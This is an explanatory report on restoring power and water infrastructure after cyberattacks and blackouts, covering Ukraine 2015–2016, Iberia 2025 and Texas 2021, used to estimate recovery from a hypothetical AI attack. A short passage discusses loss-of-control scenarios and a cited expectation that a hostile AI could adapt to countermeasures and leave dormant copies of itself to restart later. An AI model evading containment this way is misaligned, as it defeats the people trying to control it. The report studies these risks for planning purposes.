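# Restoring infrastructure after an AI attack: evidence from past cyberattacks and blackouts

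## What recovery means after an attack on infrastructure

Infrastructure recovery means returning power, water, transport and industrial systems to normal after a storm, accident or attack disables them. Utilities have much more experience recovering from storms than from attacks on the computers that run their equipment. No AI system has yet deliberately attacked such infrastructure on a large scale. If one did, and people then stopped it, how long would repairs take and how much would they cost?

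Any account of recovery from an AI attack has to start from human attacks and accidents, but "recovery" means different things in the published figures for those events. A utility that says it has "recovered" may mean only that power is back on, or it may also mean that the intruder is gone and engineers have rebuilt the control room, which can come months later.

### How a control room runs a pump

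A town might use a pump to fill its water tank. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer near the pump. The controller compares the reading with a set point (the level the operators want) and switches the motor on or off. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The actuator is the part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor or valve in a waterworks or a circuit breaker on a power line.

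The computers and controllers that run physical equipment in this way are called operational technology, or OT. Office IT covers the utility's other computers, which handle email, payroll and billing. A fault in office IT may delay a bill, while a fault in OT can make the tank overflow or leave it empty.

The pump may be many miles from the nearest employee, so the utility connects it to a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A central server polls each remote site at a fixed interval (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), displays the readings, and sends operators' commands back to the site. Many field devices also run their own programs and can keep working when the link to the control room fails. The pump may therefore keep running without SCADA, but operators can't monitor or control it from the control room. False readings can be worse than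 no readings, because operators who trust them may give commands that cause damage.

In manual operation, a technician drives to the site, starts the motor by hand and watches the gauge, or goes to a substation and closes a circuit breaker. NIST advises utilities to design systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode, in which operators do more of the work, and then to a manual mode with no automation. A single control room can supervise hundreds of sites, but running the same sites by hand takes crews on the road day and night. NIST also notes that some processes move too fast or require too much consistency for people to control reliably. A plant that depends on such a process probably has to stay shut until its controllers work again.

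### Four clocks

It helps to imagine four clocks that start together when the attack takes effect and stop at different events.

The time to restore service ends when customers have supply again, even if through a workaround. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a study by a US expert committee, describes one possible workaround for a grid with compromised controls. Operators disconnect a feeder (a line that serves a local area) from central control and run it on fixed settings, while crews check switches and measure voltage on site. This can restore supply before anyone has repaired anything.

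Eviction is complete when the defenders have removed the attacker's access from every affected system. This is slow because they have to check each device. The National Academies committee describes searching each device's memory and storage for malicious code and checking that only approved software is running, starting with the components most closely connected to those already known to be compromised. The intruder has usually been inside for some time before being detected. The committee cites a 2016 estimate by the security firm Mandiant of 140 days, on average, between breach and detection. That figure is ten years old and concerns ordinary IT networks, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. A long delay also makes backups less trustworthy, since copies made while the intruder was inside may contain the tampering.

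The rebuild period ends when the control systems work and can be trusted. The thorough method is a clean rebuild, in which engineers reinstall systems from copies known to be free of tampering. They also have to decide whether to repair or replace each device, since a repaired one may still contain hidden malicious code and a new one may be configured incorrectly. Much of the delay comes from mundane problems; the National Academies committee mentions missing license information, backups without the latest patches, and software that needs an internet connection to activate. Engineers have to run the final test on the live grid, where a wrong command can injure a line crew or wreck a customer's machinery.

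Replacement time ends when new equipment is installed in place of the damaged equipment. Replacing a ruined hard drive is quick if a spare is available. For the large power transformers at power stations and major substations, the committee repeats an earlier estimate that replacement takes months or years.

The four clocks run at the same time, so their times should not be added together, and recovery is complete when the last one stops. But progress on one can depend on another. Operators who rebuild a control room before evicting the attacker may have to rebuild it again. If they cannot route power around a failed transformer, customers must wait for its replacement, so the service clock runs as long as the replacement clock.

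News coverage mostly reports how long it takes to restore service. After the December 2015 cyberattack on Ukrainian power companies, staff closed the breakers by hand and restored all service in three to six hours, while the SCADA system was still infected, according to SANS, a security training organization. The US government's industrial control response team, ICS-CERT (2016), later found all the affected companies still working "under constrained operations". They were still running substations manually more than two months after the attack, according to a case study by CyOTE (2025), a program hosted by Idaho National Laboratory. Full recovery therefore took more than 200 times as long as restoring service.

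Operating infrastructure after service is restored but before recovery is complete has its own risks. SANS warned at the time about the risks of running a grid without an automated control center. If a storm had hit in those weeks, crews would already have been busy at the substations, and control room operators would have been unable to see what had failed.

### Three layers of cost

Cost figures need the same care because they can include three kinds of cost. The first is the victim's repair bill, which covers overtime, outside specialists, new hardware and the labor of the rebuild. The second is the victim's lost output, such as electricity it could not sell or cars it could not assemble. The third is the losses to customers and suppliers who were affected only because they depended on the victim.

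Suppose an attack costs a water utility $2 million in repairs and $1 million in unsold water, and costs businesses in its town $10 million in lost production. The cost of the attack could correctly be reported as $2 million, $3 million or $13 million, depending on which losses are included. There are also several ways to miscount. An insurance payment moves a loss from one company to another without reducing it. A factory that works extra shifts the next month has delayed some of its sales rather than lost them. Adding a brewery's lost sales to those of its bottle supplier counts the bottles twice.

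Customers' losses grow mainly while service is out and slow sharply once a workaround supplies them, but the repair bill keeps growing while the operator evicts the attacker, rebuilds systems and replaces equipment. An attack with a quick workaround can therefore leave a large repair bill and small losses elsewhere, while a long precautionary shutdown can cause large losses elsewhere even when hardly anything is broken. So multiplying the repair bill by a fixed number would be an unreliable way to estimate total damage.

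Who pays also affects how long repair takes. The National Academies committee points out that a utility with limited resources may spread restoration over a long period, even where society would gain from spending more to finish sooner. The utility pays for the faster repair, but much of the benefit goes to its customers. Past repair times therefore reflect budgets as well as engineering. A government willing to pay might speed up some repairs, though it could do little about a shortage of skilled people or transformers.

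Efforts to stop an AI attack could add to the losses. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers measures ranging from isolating one system to shutting down networks, data centers and, in the extreme case, power. These measures cause damage that grows the longer they stay in place. The resulting losses belong in the same three layers, but an estimate has to state whether it includes them, because in a severe case they could exceed the losses caused by the attack itself.

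Deaths should be counted separately from economic losses. NIST also lists danger to human life apart from production losses and harm to the economy. The National Academies committee quotes a 2012 warning that a blackout lasting weeks or months during extreme heat or cold could kill hundreds or even thousands of people. The toll depends heavily on the weather and on who relies on powered equipment. A failed transformer costs the same to replace in a mild April as in a freezing January, and a total that converted deaths into dollars would hide the most important difference between the two blackouts, which is how many people they kill.

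### When recovery is possible at all

To control engineers, "loss of control" means that operators can no longer command their equipment. The phrase has a different meaning in AI safety, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes these from everyday cases in which an AI system does something its developer or user did not intend. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Some consider them implausible, and others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible.

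Recovery concerns the "extremely costly" cases. Gruetzemacher makes the same distinction, arguing that these cases call for plans to contain the AI system, neutralize it and then recover, while the only useful work on the "impossible" cases is to make them less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a different definition, under which AI systems operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". That definition is less useful for thinking about repair because it does not separate recoverable cases from the rest.

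Any estimate of recovery assumes that people have regained control. It leaves out the worst cases, in which they never do, so it cannot be used as the expected cost of AI attacks in general. The cost of regaining control is also separate from the cost of repair. An AI system might wreck a great deal of equipment in an hour and then be easy to switch off. That event might not meet the definition, but repair crews would face the same work.

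### Choosing past cases as a guide

Whether a past case is useful evidence about an AI attack depends on whether the damage, the repair resources, and the attacker's behavior were similar.

Damage largely determines what kind of work the crews have to do. The National Academies committee observes that even a large cascading blackout can be reversed fairly quickly if no significant equipment has broken. Repairs take much longer when both equipment and control systems are damaged, because crews must inspect sites for information that the control room would normally display. Storm records may overstate how long crews need to reach a site after a cyberattack, since a hurricane floods roads and cuts off whole districts while a cyberattack leaves the roads open. However, the committee warns that investigators may treat a damaged substation as a crime scene and compromised computers as evidence,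 which can cancel some of that advantage.

Most past recoveries had outside help. American utilities lend one another crews and equipment, and after Superstorm Sandy in 2012 the US Air Force flew repair trucks from California to New York. Storms also give warning. In the week before Hurricane Katrina, Southern Company, a utility group in the American South, and its subsidiaries spent more than $7 million positioning people and supplies. An attack on many regions at once would come without warning and leave few neighboring utilities with crews to spare. Borrowed experts are also less useful for control systems than for power lines, because one utility's control system may have little in common with another's. The committee judged in 2017 that newcomers could handle routine tasks but could not quickly contribute much more.

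The attacker's behavior is the hardest of the three to match. Unlike a storm, human attackers can strike repeatedly to hinder restoration, a possibility the National Academies committee raises. Gruetzemacher expects a hostile AI system to adapt to the measures against it, perhaps by leaving dormant copies of itself to restart once people relax those measures. If that is right, cases in which the attacker struck once and left will tend to understate the time needed for eviction and for the recovery work that has to wait for it.

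Few cases pass all three tests, but a case can be a good guide to how long one part of recovery takes even if it is useless for another. For example, storm records contain a lot of evidence on how fast crews replace poles and wires, but none on how long it takes to evict an intruder, because there was no intruder.

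## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016

The best-documented case of utilities restoring power by hand after a cyberattack comes from Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies (Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo) run distribution networks, which carry electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid to homes and businesses. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in a 2021 update to CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (originally issued by ICS-CERT).

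### Six hours without power

The first breaker opened at 3:30 p.m., according to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), a paper by engineers at a US maker of grid protection equipment. Breakers at a second company began opening a minute later, and at the third around 4 p.m. At 4:10 p.m. operators at one company disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to a second account and continued. The operators then shut down the entire SCADA system, and then the remote connection into the network. One company cut off remote access just in time to save a single substation. The whole attack took about an hour.

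Shutting down SCADA stopped the attackers, but the operators could then no longer turn the power back on from the control room, so they sent technicians to the substations to close the breakers by hand. SANS reported that Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m., a little under three and a half hours after its outage began. The last areas to recover took about six hours.

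The crews had to work with poor information. Automated calls jammed Kyivoblenergo's call center for three hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The company later said this had slowed its response, because its screens were down and customers could not get through to report outages. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, suggests that the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers than to slow the response. According to Sobczak and Behr's *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016), one operator also lost backup power to a critical control center at 6 p.m., so the computers there could not restart.

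Published counts of the affected substations differ. E-ISAC counts at least 27 and says the true number is probably higher, while Idaho National Laboratory reports that the attackers opened breakers at more than 50. Whitehead and colleagues also give a figure of more than 50, but for substations that operators could no longer control remotely, some of which may never have lost power. The larger figure is more useful for estimating repair work, because a substation without remote control needs a visit even if its customers still have electricity.

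The blackout was small. It affected 225,000 customers for at most six hours, and the total was probably below 1.14 million customer-hours. Kyivoblenergo, which restored power sooner, reported about 80,000 customers affected, which at 3.35 hours each comes to 268,000 customer-hours. The other 145,000 customers add at most 870,000.

Whitehead and colleagues put the interrupted demand at just over 130 megawatts. If all of it had stayed off for six hours, the companies would have failed to deliver about 780 megawatt-hours and lost about $78,000 in sales, at an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, but expected the companies themselves to rate it as high or critical.

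The weather happened to be mild, which also limited the harm. Kyiv averages 28 degrees Fahrenheit in December, but Sobczak and Behr report highs in the 50s across parts of the country that day. Hospitals and important government buildings also had backup generators as standard practice.

### What stayed broken

The attackers had prepared for the companies' attempts to restore power, and those preparations caused most of the lasting damage. The attackers erased parts of the hard drives on workstations and servers so that the machines would not start. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the losses included finance and human resources computers, so the companies had to rebuild office systems as well as control rooms.

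At the substations, the attackers corrupted the built-in software of serial-to-Ethernet converters, which translate between the control room's network and older substation equipment. Without a working converter, a command from the control room cannot reach the breaker. E-ISAC calls this "blowing the bridges", because even a fully repaired control room could not have operated those substations.

Whitehead and colleagues report that the manufacturer could not repair the corrupted converters. In at least one case the attackers also wiped a display module inside a remote terminal unit, the box that collects a substation's readings and passes on commands. The module's manufacturer could not restore it either. The breakers and transformers were unharmed, so the companies had to replace only small electronic devices. These are far easier to obtain than a large power transformer, but the companies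 had to replace them at many sites. Nobody knows how many converters failed. E-ISAC advises other utilities to work out how many spare devices of this kind they would need to regain control.

The companies also had to get the attackers out of their networks. Whitehead and colleagues date the break-in to March 2015, nine months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory thinks the attackers may have had access since May 2014, 19 months before the blackout, which would cast doubt on every backup made in that time. In January 2016, while the companies were still working by hand, the attackers sent energy companies in Ukraine a new round of malicious emails that appeared to come from the national grid company. Sobczak and Behr found no further physical disruption. The targets were on guard by then, though the attackers may also have wanted only information.

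The best evidence of how long the companies worked without full remote control is an ICS-CERT alert published on February 25, 2016, 64 days after the attack, which reported that their operations were still constrained. CISA says the account is based on interviews with company staff and that the American team did not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC dates the start of the joint investigation to January 18, so some of the interviews may have taken place several weeks before the alert. Idaho National Laboratory nevertheless reports without qualification that the companies operated manually for two months, and adds that they could not yet operate the breakers remotely.

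Later evidence is weaker. In *Cybersecurity for Energy Delivery Systems*, a briefing for the US Department of Energy, Assante and Conway (2016), two members of the American team, describe the companies as still "in a degraded state" on March 28, day 96. But their sentence follows the February alert almost word for word, so they may have repeated the earlier finding without new evidence. In July, Sobczak and Behr wrote that the hardest-hit companies had "spent months" in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. The past tense suggests that this period had ended by then, though they give no date. Remote control therefore seems to have taken at least two months to return, and perhaps as many as seven. An estimate should use two months as the minimum, not as the time to full recovery.

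The companies kept paying for field crews, replacement devices and computer specialists into the following year, so the repair bill was almost certainly many times larger than the $78,000 in lost sales.

### Why hand operation worked

The three Ukrainian companies restored power quickly because they could still operate without their automation. This required staff near the substations and breakers that could be operated on site. The attack had opened the breakers without damaging them, so a technician only had to switch the equipment to manual mode and close them. People sometimes attribute the quick restoration to Ukraine's grid being old and primitive. This is partly true, but E-ISAC points out that the companies were attractive targets precisely because they had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations.

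The number of people mattered as much as the equipment. Whitehead and colleagues count at least 17 local dispatch centers connected to the 50 or so substations, or about three substations per center. If one crew set out from each center and needed an hour and a half per substation, including the drive, the last breaker would close after four and a half hours, which is within the range SANS reported. The hour and a half is an assumption, and the real crews may have worked differently. At the same pace, five crews would need 15 hours to cover 50 substations. Cutting field staff this much could therefore triple the length of a blackout, even if every breaker can still be operated by hand.

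The crews' practice at switching equipment by hand is harder to document. Sobczak and Behr describe the two mostly rural areas as accustomed to power cuts, and many Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for years after the end of the Soviet Union. Crews in such places presumably get more of this practice than crews on a grid that rarely fails. This is an inference from the area's history, and no one has measured how much time the experience saved.

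E-ISAC concluded that nothing about the attack was specific to Ukrainian infrastructure, though its impact could differ elsewhere. Dragos, an industrial security company, observes in its retrospective *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that grids still depend on SCADA and on substations that operators can reach remotely. A more automated utility could close its breakers by hand, as the Ukrainians did, if the breakers had local controls and it had enough qualified people within driving distance who knew the order in which to reconnect the lines. It would lose that ability if it removed the local controls or let its experienced switching staff retire without replacing them.

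Staying in manual operation is harder than starting it. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 210 people working 40-hour weeks (4.2 people to cover each site's 168 hours), not counting cover for illness or holidays. A utility could manage with fewer if it staffed only the most important substations and had crews drive between the others. SANS's description of crews at the "required" substations suggests that the Ukrainians did something like this. Even so, a company that normally runs those sites from a few desks would have trouble finding enough people for a day, let alone two months. A highly automated utility with local controls could probably restore power on the first evening as the Ukrainians did, though more slowly, and then struggle over the following weeks.

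E-ISAC recommends that utilities rehearse cutting off remote access, involve operations staff in planning the restoration, and keep the basic settings and software needed to rebuild a control system from bare machines. CISA also advises planning for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. In 2015 that would have meant deciding beforehand who had the authority to switch off SCADA. While an operator waits for permission, attackers can open breakers at more substations, which crews must then visit.

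### The 2016 attack and the damage that did not happen

On December 17, 2016, attackers cut off a single transmission substation at Kyiv for about an hour. A transmission substation handles power in bulk and feeds many distribution substations, so losing this one interrupted about 200 megawatts of demand, more than the three companies had lost together in 2015. But less energy went undelivered in total, about 200 megawatt-hours, or around a quarter of the upper limit for the 2015 attack.

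Crews again switched to manual control. Vsevolod Kovalchuk, who headed the national grid company Ukrenergo, said this was necessary because automatic control had failed, according to Softpedia's *New power outage experienced in Ukraine due to possible hack*. The crews had an easier job than in 2015. Researchers at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that the attackers had permanently disabled substation equipment in 2015 but only deactivated it in 2016, according to C4ISRNET's *Hackers’ methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack*. Restoring a single site also takes far fewer people than restoring 50. The one-hour restoration is therefore weak evidence that Ukraine had become better at recovering, although the previous year's experience may have helped.

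In June 2017 the security companies ESET and Dragos published analyses of a malicious program that ESET called Industroyer and Dragos called CrashOverride. According to E-ISAC, ESET considered it highly probable that the attackers had used the program in the December 2016 outage. Most readers saw it as a more automated version of the 2015 attack, with one part to open breakers and another to delete files and slow the recovery. The program also came with a tool for disabling protective relays, which this explanation did not obviously account for.

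A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment. If a tree falls on a line, the relay detects the surge and trips a breaker, usually within a fraction of a second. Power can flow without the relay, so an attacker who only wants a blackout has little reason to disable it.

Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, proposed in 2019 that the blackout was only the first stage of an attack meant to damage equipment when operators restored power. In his reading, the attackers planned to open the breakers, then erase files so that operators could not see the state of the substation, and finally disable the protective relays. To restore supply quickly, operators would go to the site and close the breakers by hand, as their colleagues had done in 2015, without knowing that the relays were disabled. If a fault or overload followed, nothing would disconnect the equipment in time,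 and it could burn out.

Several things support this. The relay tool makes more sense in a plan to damage equipment than in one to interrupt supply. Dragos places its use at the end of the sequence, when the power was already off and operators would next try to restore it. Slowik's team also went back to Ukrenergo's network logs rather than relying only on the malicious code, according to Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout*. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik also concluded the attackers had hoped for a much wider outage than they got. A wider outage would have put more operators under pressure to reconnect quickly.

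Still, this argument about the attackers' intentions comes from one company, Dragos, which says only that this was the most likely intention. The attackers might have disabled the relays to give the operators one more thing to fix, as they had with the converters a year earlier. Because the attempt failed, there is no damage to help us judge what they wanted. Even if it had succeeded, it might not have caused damage, because disabled relays do no harm until something goes wrong on the line, and equipment elsewhere on the grid might still have cut the current. Slowik's account of the aim is persuasive, but it gives little idea of how likely the plan was to work.

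If it had, the blackout might have lasted for weeks or months and put workers at the site in danger, according to Dragos's view as reported by Neowin. A 30-day outage would have been 720 times as long as the actual one-hour outage for customers who depended on the damaged equipment, unless the grid company had another route for the power, which it may well have had in a large city. No equipment burned out in the attack, though Ukraine has since lost a great many transformers to missiles and drones.

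Slowik's reading matters for recovery estimates even though the damage never happened. Crews restored power quickly in 2015 because they could safely close the breakers. If they suspect that someone has tampered with the relays, they have to test them before reconnecting anything. With 17 crews covering about three substations each, an extra hour of testing per substation adds about three hours to the blackout, or about ten with only five crews. A cautious utility would probably accept that delay rather than risk losing a transformer. The six hours that restoration took in 2015 may therefore be too optimistic an estimate for an attack in which operators know the relays could have been tampered with.

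### The British generator of July 2026

A recent cyber incident reportedly shut down a British power generator for four days, but much less is known about this case, and officials confirm only the outline. Michael Shanks, the UK energy minister, said that the incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and that the government had afterwards briefed the heads of energy companies, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the wider energy system was never at risk.

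The rest comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Telegraph, a British newspaper. They said that the generator was offline for four days in July and that the hackers had links to Iran. In the remarks quoted, neither the minister nor the spokesperson confirmed the length of the shutdown or named a culprit. Other outlets have repeated the four-day figure, but they all cite The Telegraph, so their reports are not independent evidence.

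The four-day figure, if correct, is the time it took to bring one plant back, while the six hours in Ukraine is the time it took to restore service to customers. No customers are known to have lost power in the attack on the plant, so the time to restore service was effectively zero. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Help Net Security that four days could count as quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Nobody has said publicly whether the hackers broke anything or whether the owner kept the plant off while specialists checked it. The owner of a tiny generator also has less reason to hurry than a company with 225,000 customers without power.

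Similar attacks on other small sites may have gone unreported. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* described this site as "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it fell far below the threshold above which generators must legally report cyber incidents. The government learned of this attack anyway, but owners of other small plants could spend days recovering from one without telling anyone, and their repair times would never enter the public record.

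## Restarting a grid after a large blackout

In Ukraine, crews could restore power by closing breakers because the high-voltage grid behind them was still live. When a whole grid collapses, closing breakers can't restore power because there is none behind them. Operators have to start power stations first, and most power stations can't start without electricity from the grid. A large gas or coal plant needs that electricity to run its pumps, fans, fuel equipment and controls.

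A black start solves this by beginning with the few generators that need no outside electricity and using them to start the others.

### From one generator to a whole grid

Operators first divide the dead grid into sections, each with its own self-starting generator, so they can restore several sections at once. These generators are typically hydroelectric plants or combustion turbines (Zou, Nikzad and colleagues, 2026, *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*). A hydro plant suits the job because it takes little power to open the gates and let water turn the turbine. Small diesel generators often supply that power (Insurance Journal, 2025).

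The operators then energize a cranking path, the set of lines and substations that carries power from the self-starting generator to the next power station. *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability standards body NERC, calls the first generator on that path the next-start unit. At first this unit only consumes power, while its pumps and fans get up to speed. It then raises its output gradually until it can run steadily and help start other stations.

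Each group of running generators and the customers they supply forms an electrical island. Operators connect some customers early, partly because generators need something to supply and partly because a long line with almost no load on it can develop dangerously high voltage. But they have to add customers in small blocks, because each new block slows the generators slightly. This lowers the island's frequency (normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America) until the generators take in more fuel or water. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers or generators, and the island may black out again.

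A common rule of thumb, according to Zou and colleagues, is to keep each block of reconnected demand below 5 percent of the generating capacity already running. An island with 100 megawatts running can add up to 5 megawatts at a time, and one with 1,000 megawatts can add 50, so a black start is slow at first and then speeds up. Zou and colleagues say the rule ignores the grid's condition, so the limit can be too low or too high. In their simulations of a small test grid, using batteries to steady the frequency shortened the restart, but Zou and colleagues note that grid operators mostly leave batteries out of their current plans.

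Finally, the operators join the islands. Two islands can both run at 50 hertz and still be out of step, with one reaching the peak of each cycle slightly before the other. Connecting them then would send a large surge through the generators, so operators adjust one island until the two match before closing the breaker between them.

Rushing any stage of the restart can undo hours of work, but delay is also risky because the batteries that operate substation equipment during a blackout last only hours.

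### Why demand comes back higher than it left

Homes that have been without power for several hours draw more electricity when it returns than they did before. Engineers call this cold load pickup. On a normal winter day, thermostats switch heaters on and off at different times, so only some are running at any moment. After a long blackout every house is cold, and all the heaters come on together. Refrigerators and water heaters do the same, and electric motors draw a brief surge as they start.

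Suppose a feeder supplies 2,000 homes, each with a 4-kilowatt heater that normally runs half the time. The heaters draw 4 megawatts on average, and everything else in the homes draws 1 megawatt, for a total of 5. After a long blackout all the heaters run at once and draw 8 megawatts, so the feeder must carry 9 megawatts.

An island with 200 megawatts running can add 10 megawatts at a time under the 5 percent rule. That is enough to reconnect two feeders that normally draw 5 megawatts each, but only one after a long blackout, when each draws 9 megawatts. If each step takes ten minutes, reconnecting 20 feeders takes 200 minutes instead of 100. A smaller island may not be able to reconnect even one feeder, because it would need 180 megawatts running, compared with 100 before the blackout. Crews would then have to split the feeder into smaller parts by hand or wait for another power station to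 start.

The extra demand fades as the reconnected houses warm up. But houses still without power keep getting colder, so a slow restart in winter makes the later steps harder.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, together about 240 times what the Ukrainian companies lost in 2015. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. Voltage in Spain rose too quickly for the grid's controls, protective devices disconnected generators, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ruled out a cyberattack early on.

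Recovery began at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the collapse, when operators re-energized a line between France and Spain, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The link to Morocco followed at 1:04 and a second French connection at 1:35. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydro plants began black starts, and by 3:30 Spain had eight islands running.

Many other local restarts failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report, lists Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia among the areas where this happened. Operators had to bring power in from neighboring zones instead.

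Portugal had a harder start because its only grid connections run to Spain, which was also dark. Its grid operator asked two plants to black start within minutes of the blackout, at 12:35 and 12:43 p.m., according to PAC World, a magazine for grid protection engineers. After failed attempts, one succeeded at 4:11 p.m. and the other at 5:26. Portugal therefore had no working island for more than three and a half hours, although nothing is known to have been seriously damaged. Restoration sped up after 6:36 p.m., when a line from Spain connected Portugal to the rest of the European grid.

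*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain received 900 megawatts from Morocco and 700 from France, with the French supply later rising to as much as 2,000. Together, these maximums could have met only about 11 percent of the demand Spain had lost. But the links also connected Spain to large, stable grids, where adding a block of customers barely changes the frequency, and gave operators another way to reach areas where black starts had failed. If France had lost power too, Spain would probably have recovered much more slowly, as Portugal's first few hours suggest.

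Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the collapse. Spain finished at about 4:00 a.m., after roughly 15 and a half hours. Early in the blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had estimated that restoration would take six to ten hours, according to Electrical Review's *Spain blackout highlights vulnerability of 'island' grids*.

These times are for the transmission grid, and customers waited longer. At about 5:00 p.m. Red Eléctrica announced that power was back in ten Spanish regions, though this can only have meant parts of them. Linnert and colleagues report that the grid was meeting only about 51 percent of Spanish demand at 11:00 p.m. Red Eléctrica (2025) says it had energized every transmission substation by 4:00 a.m. and restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7:00. By that measure, restoring service took about 18 and a half hours.

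The pace was roughly consistent with the 5 percent rule. Spain restored an average of about 1.2 gigawatts an hour until 11:00 p.m. and about 1.6 gigawatts an hour after that. It relied mostly on gas and hydro plants. The four nuclear reactors running before the blackout had supplied nearly 3.4 gigawatts in total, but they shut down safely and did not contribute to the restart.

The expert panel found several reasons for the delays besides the generators that failed to start. Voice communications broke down at local distribution companies and power plants, though the national grid operators' own systems kept working. Small solar installations also caused problems because operators could neither see nor control many of them. Reconnecting a neighborhood in daylight could therefore add generation to an island when the operators expected to add demand, and too much generation can destabilize an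 island as easily as too much demand.

European rules already required regular black-start tests, but plants still failed to start. The panel now recommends realistic tests every three years, joint training, and communications that work for at least 24 hours without public telephone networks. The tests should include running a plant on an isolated section of the grid, which is much harder than showing that the plant's engine starts.

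Spain was lucky in some ways with the timing of its blackout. The government's official inquiry, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, describes demand before the collapse as low but normal for a mild Monday at midday. Few homes would have needed much heating or cooling when the power returned, so cold load pickup was probably modest. In a January freeze, operators would have had to reconnect customers in smaller blocks, and the restart would have taken longer.

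### North America in 2003 and Texas in 2021

The blackout of August 14, 2003, affected about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it reported that some parts of the United States waited four days for power and that parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. As in Spain, the surrounding grids stayed live and could help with the restart. Recovery still took longer than in Spain, which shows that having live grids nearby does not guarantee recovery within a day. Even after the lines are energized, a region may not have enough power stations running to supply everyone.

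Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021. Extreme cold shut down power plants and gas supplies while demand for heating rose. To keep the rest of the grid running, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers, eventually cutting 20,000 megawatts of demand. Generators there may disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency stays below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. According to the federal inquiry into the outages, it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, the grid would have lost many more generators and probably collapsed.

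A restart might then have gone badly, because the cold that threatened the grid had also disabled many of the generators meant to restart it. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that nine of the 13 main black-start generators in Texas had trouble at some point during the freeze, as did six of the 15 backups.

FERC and NERC found that the Texas black-start plan relied heavily on natural gas. The gas industry needs electricity to produce and move gas, so in a total blackout the first generators might have no fuel until someone restored power to the gas system. Some plants store fuel oil as a backup, and the FERC and NERC study recommends testing whether these plants can start entirely on oil. It also found that ERCOT had used simulations to check that it had enough black-start generators. Such a check is only useful if the simulations allow for one cold spell disabling several of them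 at once.

Texas would also have had less outside help than Spain, because most of the state runs on its own grid, with only limited connections to its neighbors. ERCOT's chief executive said at the time that a collapse could have left Texans without power for months. No one can check this, and he was defending an unpopular decision to cut off some customers' power. But Texas would have had to restart with frozen generators, little gas and little power from neighboring grids, so Spain's 15 and a half hours would be a poor guide to how long it would have taken.

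### Deaths and costs

Published death tolls depend on whether someone counted individual deaths or estimated how many more people died than usual. According to the Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, at least seven people died in Spain, including three members of one family, believed to have died from the fumes of a faulty generator at home, and a person killed in a house fire. This count of known cases could miss deaths from illnesses that the blackout made worse.

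The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout with the number normally expected. They estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in the city alone, many more than the handful that news reports linked to it at the time.

The two methods also give different death tolls for Texas. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from exposure to cold. A *BuzzFeed News* analysis of excess deaths estimated about 700, with a range of 426 to 978. Both figures include people the storm would have killed even if the power had stayed on. Still, the Texas toll was far higher than Spain's, probably in large part because of the weather.

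Cost estimates vary at least as much. CEOE, the main Spanish employers' federation, put the cost of the 2025 blackout at €1.6 billion, while the investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. Both estimates came out within days, before anyone could tell how much business companies had lost for good. The task force on the 2003 blackout cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States, and Zou and colleagues use about $6 billion.

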